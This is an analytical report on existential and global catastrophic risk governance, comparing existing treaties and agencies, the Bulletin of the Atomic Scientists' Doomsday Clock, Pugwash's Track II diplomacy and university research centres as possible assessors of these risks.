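# Who should assess existential risk? Research centres, scientists' networks and the options for an international body

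## What is existential risk, and who watches for it now?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Researchers usually have in mind a large nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, runaway climate change, an asteroid impact, a supervolcano eruption, or artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control. *Global existential risks*, a briefing from the Canadian government's foresight unit, Policy Horizons Canada, notes that no standard list exists.

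Different international organisations deal with different dangers of this kind, but none is responsible for assessing them together. University research centres have done part of that work over the past twenty years, and networks of scientists have done so since the first atomic bombs, both without a mandate from governments. Whether the world needs a standing international body for this work depends on what the body would assess and what existing organisations already do.

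### What the terms mean

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, coined the term "existential risk" in *Existential risks* (2002) for threats that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or destroy its potential. He mentioned potential in order to include futures in which people survive but permanently lose most of what they might have achieved. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, shortened the definition in *The precipice* (2020): an existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk is a risk of that happening. Ord counts extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which nobody recovers, and a lasting dystopia in which civilisation continues in a form with little or no value.

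Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds at least two faults in defining existential catastrophe simply as extinction, one of them being that humanity is bound to die out at some point anyway. A definition therefore needs to specify what is lost, and there is no agreement on that. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council, collect the competing definitions and conclude that none is settled. Their own working definition covers extinction and the irreversible collapse of society worldwide, but does not obviously include Ord's dystopia. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning and research organisation, sets a lower threshold, including disasters that kill a large part of the world's people and leave the survivors unable to rebuild to current standards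 of living. Such a disaster would qualify even if the survivors could recover to the living standards of 1950 but never exceed them.

The choice of definition matters for an international body. States could probably agree that extinction is bad, but whether a stable but unattractive future amounts to a loss of potential depends on values. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field, argues that abstract definitions hide moral and empirical assumptions that influence which risks are put first. The people choosing the definitions are also a narrow group. Authors in the United States and Britain account for 64.8% of the publications that Sundaram and Mani found in the Scopus database, and authors in Africa for 1.1%.

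Global catastrophic risks are risks of worldwide disaster, and existential risks are their extreme subset. The usual threshold is the death of at least 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people today, which the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation, proposed in 2016. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković had earlier suggested 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss. *A safe governance space for humanity* (Fisher and Sandberg, 2022) uses a similar test of harm to tens of millions of people or costs in the trillions. Luke Kemp and colleagues proposed a higher threshold in 2022, the death of 25% of the population combined with severe disruption of systems such as food supply, to reserve the term for events without historical precedent.

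These thresholds are far enough apart to cover different kinds of disaster. Covid-19 killed 7 million people on the count that Sundaram and Mani use and perhaps 20 million on the highest estimates they cite, so it may have passed the 10-million threshold, but it came nowhere near killing 10% of the world's population. Even at the highest estimate of 100 million deaths, the 1918 influenza killed only 5.4% of the people then alive. A body with the lowest threshold in its mandate would spend much of its time on bad pandemics, while one with the highest would have almost no past cases to learn from. Sundaram and Mani call the 10% figure arbitrary and then adopt it, which seems fair, because it gives a sense of scale and it matters little whether a given disaster would kill 9% or 11%.

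### How a war becomes a famine

A death toll measures the outcome of a catastrophe, not how it unfolds. In a nuclear war, the hazard (the event that may do harm) is the exchange of weapons. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) reports that nuclear strikes on large cities would kill 80–95% of people within a radius of 1 to 4 km. If enough cities burn, firestorms carry soot into the stratosphere. The soot blocks sunlight, temperatures fall, harvests fail, and people starve even in countries far from any strike. Researchers call such a sequence, in which each failure causes the next, a cascade.

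How many people starve depends on vulnerability, the weakness that lets a hazard do its harm. Here that means food stocks, the crops a country can grow in the cold, and its dependence on trade. Countries differ a good deal in this. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, writing for Adapt Research, judge New Zealand relatively well placed because it produces so much food, though even there they see a need for preparation. Disaster researchers put the relation in a short formula:

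risk = hazard × vulnerability

Because the two factors are multiplied, reducing either one reduces the whole risk. Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas added in 2018 that an extreme value of either can turn an ordinary risk into an existential one. For example, a moderate hazard could become an existential risk if it struck a world that was fragile enough.

Shahar Avin and colleagues, whose scheme Sundaram and Mani also describe, break the sequence down further. They ask which critical system fails, how the harm spreads round the globe, and why prevention or mitigation did not work. In the nuclear case, the food system fails, soot in the stratosphere spreads the harm, and deterrence breaks down with no plan for feeding people afterwards. Their own example is an asteroid strike, in which the food system also fails, but dust spreads the harm and there is no means of deflecting the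 asteroid.

It is much less clear whether the war would be an existential catastrophe as well as a global one, and *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* (Scouras, 2019) poses this as a question. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a disaster would cause extinction only if it killed virtually everyone across all the environments that people inhabit and left any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce. A famine that spared a few food-producing islands would not do that directly, so the worry is about what would follow. Rhodes and Kemp treat a global collapse as the lower bound of existential risk, because nobody knows how one would unfold in a world that still had weapons of mass destruction. An assessment that counted only the deaths in the first few years would therefore miss the later events that determine whether the damage lasts a century or is permanent.

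### Four jobs that proposals run together

People who want these risks better governed tend to ask for several things at once. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2022* (2022) opens with a call for "new forms of global governance" and a multi-risk perspective, which could mean almost anything, from a yearly report to a world regulator. Rhodes and Kemp regret in a single sentence that no central body has the power to coordinate responses to catastrophic risks or to foresee them. Coordination and foresight are different kinds of work, and at least four kinds should be distinguished.

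Assessing means reaching a reasoned judgement of what could happen, how likely it is, how bad it would be and how sure the assessors are. For nuclear war, that would include estimates of how much soot rises from a burning city and how far the wheat harvest then falls. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a scientific body whose members are states, does this for the climate in large reports about every five years. Assessment requires time, access to evidence and a reputation for honesty, but not power over anybody.

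A warning is a statement, made early enough for someone to act, that a particular danger has come close or is growing. Issuing one requires continuous monitoring, a threshold fixed in advance and a person with the authority to announce that the danger has reached it, as in the existing systems for asteroids and pandemics. Reports published every five years are too infrequent to provide such warnings.

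Coordinating a response means getting states and agencies to act together once a crisis has started, for example by moving grain to countries whose harvests have failed. This requires staff, supplies and prior agreements about who does what.

Regulating means making binding rules and checking that states or companies keep them. The resources for this vary widely, even between neighbouring fields. In 2019 the organisation that polices the ban on chemical weapons had around 500 staff, a budget of about €70 million and its own inspectors. According to Rhodes and Kemp, the convention against biological weapons had a support unit of three people and no verification system.

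Assessing risks and enforcing rules differ in their politics as much as in their budgets. A nuclear-armed state might tolerate an unwelcome report on how nuclear war would affect farming, but would very likely refuse to accept a body that could order it to disarm. If one organisation did both, resistance to its rules could block its report. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos surveyed proposals for AI alone and found seven models of institution, listing scientific consensus-building separately from emergency response and the enforcement of standards.

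### Who covers what

Catherine Rhodes and Luke Kemp, then both at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, produced the widest inventory of existing arrangements. They first published it in January 2020, and it describes arrangements as of 2019. For each of eight hazards, they charted the treaties, intergovernmental organisations, expert networks and campaign groups that deal with it, and noted what these covered and left open. They did the same for inequality and ecological collapse, which they treat as drivers that make societies more fragile. They describe the charts as representative rather than exhaustive, and the judgements of quality are their own and are qualitative. They could not determine how far intelligence agencies share information about emerging dangers.

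The table follows their mapping for seven hazards, with details on weapons, pandemics and asteroids from Sundaram and Mani's later review.

| Hazard | Who covers it | Is the worst case in the mandate? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Non-Proliferation Treaty and other treaties; International Atomic Energy Agency (inspections); UN Security Council | Preventing war: yes. Famine and other after-effects: largely no |
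| Biological weapons | Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention; UN Security Council | The ban applies at any scale, but without verification and with only general provisions on response |
| Pandemics | World Health Organization (WHO), under the International Health Regulations | Unclear |
| Climate change | UN climate convention and Paris Agreement; IPCC for the science | Partly: no mechanism for tipping points or sudden catastrophe |
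| Asteroids | UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space; two expert networks | Detection and deflection: yes. Surviving an impact: very little |
| AI | No body for highly capable AI in 2019; the UN has since created a scientific panel on AI | No binding international rules in 2019 |
| Supervolcanoes | Scientific associations and national observatories | No organisation has a mandate |

The amount of law listed for a risk is a poor guide to whether anyone is assessing the worst case. Climate change has a framework convention, the Paris Agreement and a dedicated scientific panel, yet Rhodes and Kemp find that its governance concentrates on average outcomes and neglects "tail risks", which are unlikely but far worse outcomes. Nuclear weapons are covered by several major treaties, but these contain almost nothing about how to feed the survivors of a nuclear war.

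More frequent hazards don't always get more coverage either. Rhodes and Kemp estimate that super-eruptions happen roughly once every 17,000 years and globally catastrophic asteroid impacts once every several hundred thousand, but of the two, only asteroid impacts have a UN committee, a warning network and a planning group. One likely reason is that space agencies can do something about an asteroid, whereas nobody can stop an eruption. That would explain why money went to preventing impacts and not eruptions, but it doesn't justify the lack of plans for surviving either one.

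Those limited plans rely on the UN's general arrangements for disasters. For nuclear war, asteroids and volcanic eruptions, Rhodes and Kemp point to the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the Sendai Framework, the disaster risk agreement that the UN General Assembly endorsed in 2015. Both focus on natural hazards well below the catastrophic scale. The specialised regimes for all three risks therefore depend on the same general arrangements, whose mandate for disasters of this size is doubtful.

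A 2019 mapping has aged unevenly. Its pandemic chapter held up rather well. It called national preparedness inadequate and noted that states put their own populations first, and a few months later governments responded to Covid-19 with very little coordination. The AI chapter is the most dated, because the technology and the number of initiatives have grown so much. Even so, *Solutions for frontier AI safety*, a later paper, still rates existing efforts as insufficient for the extreme risks of the most advanced models. Sundaram and Mani found in May 2025 that governance was still fragmented and organised hazard by hazard, but they relied partly on the 2019 mapping, so their finding is not fully independent of it.

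### What UN documents mention

Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, measured international attention differently. They searched the UN Digital Library, the UN's large online collection of its own documents, for discussions of existential risks and counted the mentions by type of risk. Of 97 mentions, 67 (69%) concerned nuclear war. They describe mentions of other risks, or of existential risks as a category, as scant. They infer that the UN pays these threats too little attention, and urge member states to press for action on AI, synthetic biology, geoengineering and supervolcanoes, similar to what already exists for nuclear war and near-Earth objects.

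The count is decent evidence that when UN documents discuss threats to human survival as such, they mostly mean nuclear weapons. It is weaker evidence that the UN neglects other threats, because it doesn't measure programmes or budgets. The WHO could work on pandemics for decades without describing them as a threat to the species, and a search for that kind of language would miss the work. A search can also pick up irrelevant mentions. Sundaram and Mani, searching academic databases, complain that "existential risk" keeps turning up in publications on other subjects, such as the survival of an industry. With only 97 mentions in total, a few missed or irrelevant ones would shift the percentages.

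Getting from the 69% to "inadequate" also requires some idea of what the right share would be. Policy Horizons Canada reports that critics, including Steven Pinker, consider the familiar existential risks other than large-scale nuclear war improbable or too far off to deserve much money. On that view, the balance in the UN's documents is about right. Someone who thinks engineered pandemics or AI are more dangerous than nuclear war will think the same balance is badly wrong. Deciding between these views requires comparing the risks themselves, which the count doesn't do. The near-absence of the category is harder to explain away, and it fits what Rhodes and Kemp found by a different method, that no part of the UN is responsible for assessing these dangers together.

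### The case for looking across hazards

The argument for giving someone that job starts with the food system. Nuclear winter, a super-eruption and a large asteroid would all darken the sky and ruin harvests, and Rhodes and Kemp note that the resulting emergencies would be similar. Research on feeding people through several years without normal crops would help with all three, but neither a nuclear agency nor an association of volcanologists has much reason to pay for it. Several hazards also share underlying causes. Hostility between great powers, for example, raises the chance of nuclear war and makes it harder to cooperate on a pandemic.

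Hazards also act on each other, so assessing each one separately can understate the total risk even when every assessment is accurate. Climate change strains food supplies, trade and migration, and Policy Horizons Canada thinks this is making a "polycrisis" more likely, in which several stressed systems fail together and do more damage than they would separately. Sundaram and Mani give the example of AI amplifying other dangers, and doubt that present arrangements would detect it.

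Governments have limited money and attention, so they have to set priorities, but the mismatch between asteroids and supervolcanoes suggests that nobody is comparing the threats in the table. Work in the United States shows that a comparison is possible, at least in outline. A 2022 law required the US authorities to assess global catastrophic risk, and RAND (2024) did this for six threats: AI, asteroids and comets, sudden climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. Sundaram and Mani remark that the law's criteria for choosing its examples are unclear. Any international version should guard against the same problem, because choosing which threats to list is already a judgement about what matters.

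Officials' views give this some support. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the UN and the European Commission, along with people from civil society and business. They met a good deal of scepticism, but still concluded that there is value in treating the governance of these risks as one challenge. Their subject was emerging technology, so the finding applies more readily to AI and biotechnology than to volcanoes. A more familiar argument gives good reason for international action on each hazard, but has no bearing on whether one organisation should look at all of them. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), the Oxford centre that has since closed, pointed out that reducing such risks is a global public good. Everyone benefits whoever pays for it, so single nations underinvest.

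One objection to a general panel is that the specialised bodies know their hazards better. The WHO works with more than 800 collaborating centres in 80 countries, and the World Organization of Volcano Observatories links 80 observatories in 33 countries. A general panel would have a few dozen experts and would rely on others for nearly everything it knew. It might also make mistakes that a specialist would have caught, or obscure the differences between hazards by putting them in one ranking. For example, astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit, while a nuclear war depends on what a handful of leaders decide.

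The objection is right about hazard science, and a new body that tried to redo the WHO's epidemiology or the IPCC's climate modelling would waste its money. It is weaker where the expertise exists but no organisation has the mandate to use it. The WHO can say far more than any general panel about how a new virus would spread. But neither the WHO nor the organisations that deal with food have the mandate to estimate how many people would die if that virus arrived in the year after a failed world harvest.

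## How do the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and Pugwash assess danger?

Two organisations founded by scientists have followed the gravest man-made dangers since early in the nuclear age. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists publishes a magazine and sets the Doomsday Clock. The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs bring scientists, former officials and other specialists from rival countries together for private talks. Both assess danger, but for different audiences, and neither set out to compare all the risks to humanity.

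### The Doomsday Clock

Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and University of Chicago scientists who had helped develop the first atomic weapons founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945. Two years later the newsletter became a magazine, and the artist Martyl Langsdorf drew a clock set to seven minutes to midnight for its first cover. According to the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*, she picked that time because it looked right on the page.

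For the next quarter of a century the editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, decided whether to move the hands. He talked to scientists and policy experts around the world and explained his thinking in the magazine. After he died in 1973, the decision passed to a group, which Axios' *What to know about 2023's Doomsday Clock announcement* (2023) identifies as the Bulletin's Science and Security Board. But that board has existed in its present form only since 2008, when a vote divided the old board of directors into one body for governance and another for science and security, according to the Bulletin's *Science and Security Board*.

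The Science and Security Board has 18 members, with backgrounds ranging from diplomacy and military history to nuclear science, and its chair is Daniel Holz, a professor at the University of Chicago. According to UChicago News' *The Doomsday Clock, explained*, the members meet twice a year to discuss events, policies and trends. They also consult colleagues in other disciplines and the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors, which includes eight Nobel laureates. The Bulletin announces the Clock's setting in late January.

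Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, described in two interviews how the experts set the Clock. In Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock* she said that they have to set aside all nuance and answer whether things are getting better, getting worse or staying the same. In The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock* she said that nobody feeds data into a computer to get the time. The experts, who each know one part of the subject well, therefore set the hands by discussing the question and reaching a collective judgement.

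On 27 January 2026 the board set the Clock at 85 seconds to midnight, four seconds closer than the year before and the closest ever. It explained the decision in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026). Three conflicts involving nuclear-armed states had threatened to escalate during 2025: the war in Ukraine, the fighting between India and Pakistan in May, and the Israeli and American attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June. China was adding warheads, the United States was planning a missile defence system with interceptors in space, and New START, the last major treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, was about to expire. On climate, the board cited record carbon dioxide and sea levels and condemned the Trump administration's energy policy.

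The other reasons came from biology and computing. In December 2024 scientists from nine countries had warned against making "mirror life", cells built from mirror images of the molecules in known organisms. Such cells might escape the normal controls on growth, spread through every ecosystem and kill people, animals and plants on a huge scale. The board also worried that AI could help to design new pathogens and would flood public debate with false information, and that armed forces were adopting it despite its dangers.

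The board reasons across hazards, which the specialised agencies rarely have a mandate to do. For example, it argues that the rise of nationalist autocracies worsens the nuclear, climate and technological threats by making cooperation harder, though it does not count that rise as an existential threat in itself.

### Is the Clock an assessment?

The Clock has no probability scale, so a change from 89 to 85 seconds doesn't correspond to any change in the chance of a catastrophe. It also has no time horizon. It covers both nuclear war, which the Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025) said could end civilisation in an afternoon, and climate change, which does its damage over decades. The Bulletin doesn't define midnight precisely enough for a reader to know whether it means human extinction or a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity.

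Even as a record of changes over time, the Clock is hard to read. Popular Science's *What the heck is the Doomsday Clock* reported an earlier move of 30 seconds, to two minutes to midnight, while the move in 2026 was four seconds. Either the danger grew much more in the earlier year, or each second represents more danger as midnight approaches. Because the scale ends at midnight, a board that finds each year a little worse than the last has to take smaller steps to avoid reaching it.

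The claim that the world is closer to catastrophe than ever has a related problem. Each year the experts judge whether things have improved or deteriorated, but the public sees an absolute position. That position is the sum of nearly eighty years of moves by different people, starting from a time that an artist chose for its looks. The claim implies that January 2026 was more dangerous than any moment of the Cold War, including the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. That could be true, but the accumulated moves would produce the same ranking even if nobody had compared 2026 with 1962 directly.

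The Bulletin publishes no weights for the different threats. If the United States and Russia signed a successor to New START in the same year that a laboratory came close to making a mirror cell, the two events might cancel out and leave the Doomsday Clock at 85 seconds to midnight. A government deciding where to spend money would want to know that the nuclear danger had fallen and the biological danger had risen.

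Nobody can score the Clock's accuracy either. If a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on a hundred different days, anyone can check whether it rained on about thirty of them. If 2026 passes without a catastrophe, the setting of 85 seconds will be neither right nor wrong. Forecasts of extinction are hard to score by any method, because nobody would survive to check them, but forecasts of many events that lead towards it can be scored. The board wrote in January that the United States might be considering new explosive nuclear tests. If it had given a probability and a date, readers could later have compared the estimate with what happened.

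The Bulletin replies that the Clock is a means of communication. Bronson told Esquire Singapore that large existential issues can overwhelm people and that science can put them off, whereas a simple, blunt image gives them something to talk about. The Bulletin describes itself as, at its core, a media organisation. This answers most of the criticism, since it is unreasonable to expect error bars from a symbol. But the Bulletin also calls the Clock an indicator of the world's vulnerability and presents "the closest it has ever been" as news, which many readers will take for a measurement.

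The written statement is better evidence than the number. It has a separate part on each field, such as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sliding further down a slippery nuclear slope* (2026), and an outside specialist could check most of the facts in these parts. But the board mixes its analysis with advice, some of it partisan in effect. For example, it asks the US Congress to repudiate what it calls President Trump's war on renewable energy. Mixing the two is normal for a magazine, but it gives officials who dislike the advice an easy reason to ignore the analysis.

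### Pugwash and its private meetings

Pugwash grew out of an accident in March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, Castle Bravo, proved much more powerful than expected. Fallout landed on a Japanese fishing boat outside the exclusion zone, and one of the crew died. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) describes how the accident led scientists to challenge official claims that fallout was hardly a danger to health.

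The British philosopher Bertrand Russell worked closely with the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie to draft a public warning. It appeared on 9 July 1955 as the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, with eleven signatories, almost all Nobel laureates. Only one, the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld, came from the Soviet bloc. The signatories wrote that the hydrogen bomb had put humanity's future in doubt, and urged scientists from East and West to meet to discuss what to do.

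Twenty-two scientists from ten countries met in July 1957 in the Canadian fishing village of Pugwash, on the estate of the industrialist Cyrus Eaton. Their stated purpose was to "assess the perils to humanity" from weapons of mass destruction, but conversation soon became at least as important. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran Pugwash for its first sixteen years, wrote in 1958 that meeting mattered as much as the subjects discussed.

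Pugwash invited scientists as individuals, not as representatives of a government. They talked in private, and afterwards Pugwash published a statement of the main findings and recommendations. A Soviet physicist could therefore try out an idea that the Soviet government had not adopted, and an American could reply without committing the US government. Private talks between people who do not formally represent their governments are a form of unofficial diplomacy, often called Track II. Under the charter that Pugwash (2026) adopted in April, participants still take part as individuals, and there is no formal membership.

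A central committee chose the topics and participants, and national groups gave Pugwash a base in each country. Pugwash had ten such groups by 1962 and now has groups in more than thirty countries and regions. During the Cold War, the national groups followed nuclear developments at home and reported them to the committee, which is roughly the flow of information that an international assessment would need. In 1964 Pugwash added study groups on particular subjects, including biological weapons and European security. *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, an account on the Nobel Prize website, reports more than 275 meetings by September 2002, with over 4,000 participants.

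Pugwash was only partly independent of governments. Communist countries sent what were in effect official delegations, and in the 1960s the host country's academy of science paid for each conference. Kraft and colleagues note that one political scientist doubted in 1971 whether Pugwash always counted as a non-governmental organisation. Historians have also asked what links the Western participants had with government agencies. Pugwash depended to some extent on such ties, since a Soviet scientist with no connection to his government would have had nobody in it to take a message to.

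### Did the talks change arms control?

Supporters most often cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against incoming missiles. The argument for limiting these defences is that a determined enemy can overwhelm them by building more missiles, which leaves both sides with larger arsenals and makes nobody safer. The physicist Frank von Hippel (1989) reports that American scientists put this argument to Soviet colleagues in informal talks in 1964 and proposed a treaty to limit ABM systems.

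For those talks to have caused the treaty, the Soviet scientists had to be persuaded, they had to reach their leaders, the leaders had to change their minds because of what they heard, and the negotiations had to depend on that change. Von Hippel's account supports the beginning of this chain. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, whose book *Unarmed Forces* is still the main work on Soviet Pugwash, goes further, crediting Pugwash with a role in preparing both the ABM Treaty and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. He makes a related case for the 1963 test ban treaty, which banned its parties from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. A reviewer in *Physics Today* calls his argument powerful and praises the detail with which he follows Nikita Khrushchev's changing views on the ban.

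On a rival account, Pugwash may have helped Soviet experts to understand the American position sooner, but the two governments might well have reached some agreement without it. Specialists in the United States had worked out the case against missile defences, and their own government adopted it as the basis for negotiations. By the late 1960s both superpowers also had their own reasons for restraint, including the cost of the Cold War and growing unrest within their blocs.

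The records don't settle the matter. Many of the official documents remain classified, and Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, names the privacy of the meetings and the organisation's complicated structure as further obstacles. Some of the best sources come from people with an interest in the answer. The scholarly review forum ISSF calls a report by Mikhail Millionshchikov, head of the Soviet Pugwash group, particularly valuable, but he wrote it to justify continued support from his government and so had reason to make Pugwash look useful. The choice of cases is also a problem, because the ABM Treaty attracts attention as a concluded agreement, while meetings that led nowhere left historians less to study.

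Opinions of Pugwash as a whole also differ. Kubbig (1998), using sources that nobody had systematically evaluated before, describes the scientists as icebreakers during the Cold War and the Vietnam War, but finds clear limits to what they could do. More hostile writers have portrayed Western scientists who campaigned for arms control as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. Kraft and colleagues think that Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion in which governments make policy and may also have influenced policy directly, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

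If Pugwash did help with the ABM Treaty, it did so by passing on an explanation of how a weapon would affect an adversary's behaviour. An assessment needs explanations of this kind, and rival states are more likely to accept one if their own experts have had the chance to challenge it. But Pugwash did not estimate how likely a nuclear war was, or compare that danger with any other.

### Their work in 2025 and 2026

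Pugwash still works mainly on nuclear weapons. British Pugwash's *Annual Report of the Executive Committee 2025* (2026) lists a workshop in Istanbul in January 2025, whose topics included relations between NATO and Russia, and a visit to Tehran in May, where Pugwash's leaders held a workshop with members of the Iranian strategic community. Within weeks, Israel and then the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites. The timing shows how little control a private channel has over events, though it would be unreasonable to expect a visit by scientists to prevent a war. In October 2025, a revived working group on chemical and biological weapons met online with more than 75 participants. The yearly conference, held in Hiroshima in November, drew 180 people from 40 countries, fewer than the 223 from 47 countries who met in Munich in 1977.

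The Hiroshima meeting ended with a declaration that nuclear powers must never use their weapons, as The Japan Times reported. Open Nuclear Network's *External Activities* records that one of its analysts, who took part in both the main conference and the one for students and young professionals, led an exercise there on nuclear forecasts for 2026. The exercise is a small sign that people in this network are open to methods that produce checkable estimates.

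In July 2026 Pugwash gathered 20 specialists in Rome, some of them from industry, to discuss AI and nuclear weapons. According to Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), the participants explained that a person who approves the final decision is in control only in name if software has already selected the information, framed the options and used up most of the time for reflection. They also noted that AI companies often know little about nuclear issues, and that governments know too little about how commercial systems work. The report gives no probabilities, and Pugwash warns against reading it as a consensus.

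The Bulletin and Pugwash also work together. In July 2025 they helped host a meeting in Chicago of about 20 Nobel laureates and 60 nuclear experts. Its off-the-record panels covered nuclear winter and the role of AI in nuclear command, according to Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025). The participants issued 14 recommendations. A year later Pugwash helped organise a second assembly, at the Vatican, where participants called for an international treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI in nuclear weapons operations, according to Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026). The participants at both meetings had the expertise to produce an assessment, but each meeting lasted three days and mainly produced a declaration.

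Pugwash finds it harder to stay neutral when it takes positions on current wars. In March 2026 Pugwash (2026) expressed "unequivocal condemnation" of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, while calling on all sides to stop fighting. A month later its council adopted the charter, which describes Pugwash as a neutral platform for dialogue. The condemnation is compatible with the charter if neutrality means applying international law to everyone, but officials in Washington or Jerusalem may disagree. The founders were more careful to appear neutral. Russell insisted that the first conference should look politically neutral, and Pugwash later broke with Eaton, its first patron, because Americans had come to regard his anti-war activities as pro-Soviet.

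### What they could add to an assessment

The Bulletin reaches the public and Pugwash reaches specialists with access to rival governments, so they would be useful at different stages of an assessment. Pugwash could help most during drafting. If a chapter covered how a war between the United States and China might turn nuclear, American, Chinese and Russian specialists could review a draft in private and point out where it misreads their country's doctrine or relies on one side's sources. Pugwash has the contacts for this, and its latest news in October 2026 included a meeting in Beijing on nuclear risk reduction and disruptive technologies. Its national groups could also find reviewers in countries that existential risk research has largely left out.

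Private talks are a poor source of evidence for a public report, though, because readers can't check a claim without knowing who made it. The report's authors would do better to use the meetings to find errors and disagreements, and then look for evidence they can cite. Where a disagreement persists, they could publish both positions without naming who held them.

The Bulletin could help review drafts on nuclear weapons, climate and new technologies, and above all it could publicise the result. It publishes a magazine every two months and has a free website, where more than half of the visitors come from outside the United States. Its announcement each January makes the news, and a new scientific body would take years to build up that kind of attention. The board could keep the Clock and publish a short table beside it, with a range of probabilities for each threat over a stated period, the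 reasons for any change since the previous year, and the points on which its members disagree.

Either organisation would have to change a good deal to run a full assessment itself, starting with its staff. The Bulletin's eighteen experts, who meet twice a year, can reach a judgement, but they can't review the literature on half a dozen hazards and keep the review up to date. Pugwash has only a small secretariat. In June 2026 it announced its first Pugwash-Carnegie fellow, whose work includes supporting a project on the effects of a nuclear war (Pugwash, 2026). This is a start, but a standing assessment would need permanent analysts for each field, and others to study how the hazards interact.

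The methods would have to change too. Assessors would need fixed definitions and the same questions every time, so that answers could be compared from year to year. Each expert should write down an estimate before the group discusses it, so that the most senior or most confident person can't sway the others. Assessors would also have to cover more risks. The Bulletin restricts itself to man-made threats and Pugwash to war, weapons of mass destruction and emerging technologies, so neither covers asteroids or supervolcanoes. The people who estimate the risks should not also write the declarations.

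Money is the other constraint. Associations Now (2018) reported that the Bulletin had relied largely on grants and magazine subscriptions. Pugwash relies on its national groups, on donations and help in kind, and on grants from governments and foundations, some of them tied to particular projects. A project grant can pay for a workshop or a report, but it doesn't guarantee that the same team will be there in five years to repeat the exercise. A permanent assessment would need core funding for many years, from enough donors that none could threaten to close it down over an unwelcome finding.

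Pugwash would also risk losing access to some specialists if it became the assessor. Russian or Iranian specialists come to its meetings partly because nothing said there becomes an official verdict on their country. If Pugwash published estimates of which governments were most likely to start a nuclear war, some of these specialists would probably stop coming, and the assessment would lose the access that had made Pugwash useful. Reviewing another body's drafts would endanger these private talks much less than running the assessment.

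## What can research centres such as those at Cambridge and Oxford contribute?

A few research centres employ analysts to compare one hazard with another, whereas the Bulletin and Pugwash have no permanent team for this. Over the past decade, researchers in and around these centres have written reports for a foreign ministry, a UN office and a private foundation. Those reports are the best available evidence on whether the centres could produce an assessment regularly.

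### The centres

Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, three years after he coined the term "existential risk". Its researchers drew largely on philosophy and supplied much of the field's vocabulary and several of its best-known books. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) found that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), on the dangers of AI, has more citations than the other leading works in the field.

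FHI closed on 16 April 2024. According to its closing notice, its relations with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, had been deteriorating for years. The faculty froze FHI's fundraising and hiring from 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The university said little in public, so this is only FHI's account. If it is right, FHI did not close for lack of donors, and anyone relying on a university centre for a long series of reports runs the risk that its host will end the work for its own reasons.

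At Cambridge, the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, started the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Sundaram and Mani, who both work there, date it to 2011. Much of CSER's work belongs to what they describe as a newer wave of research, which draws on many disciplines and studies how failures spread from one system to another. The usual methods of this newer research include horizon scanning (a systematic search for early signs of new dangers), structured surveys of experts, and scenario exercises. In 2023 Cambridge made CSER part of a larger Institute for Technology and Humanity. CSER's researchers continued to publish after FHI closed, and they have submitted evidence to a House of Lords committee on risk planning. They also built a network of researchers and policymakers with the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance,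 a Geneva organisation that works with the UN.

Two organisations outside the universities do related work. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American think tank, was also founded in 2011. Its director, Seth Baum, is one of the field's two most published authors. The Global Challenges Foundation, set up in 2012 with money from the Swedish investor László Szombatfalvy, funds research and publishes the results.

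### A report for the Finnish foreign ministry

The Global Priorities Project, a policy group with close ties to FHI, produced *Existential Risk* (2017), a report on what diplomats could do about these dangers. Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs funded the report. It summarised existing research on the risks rather than making new estimates, and then looked for the most useful international measures.

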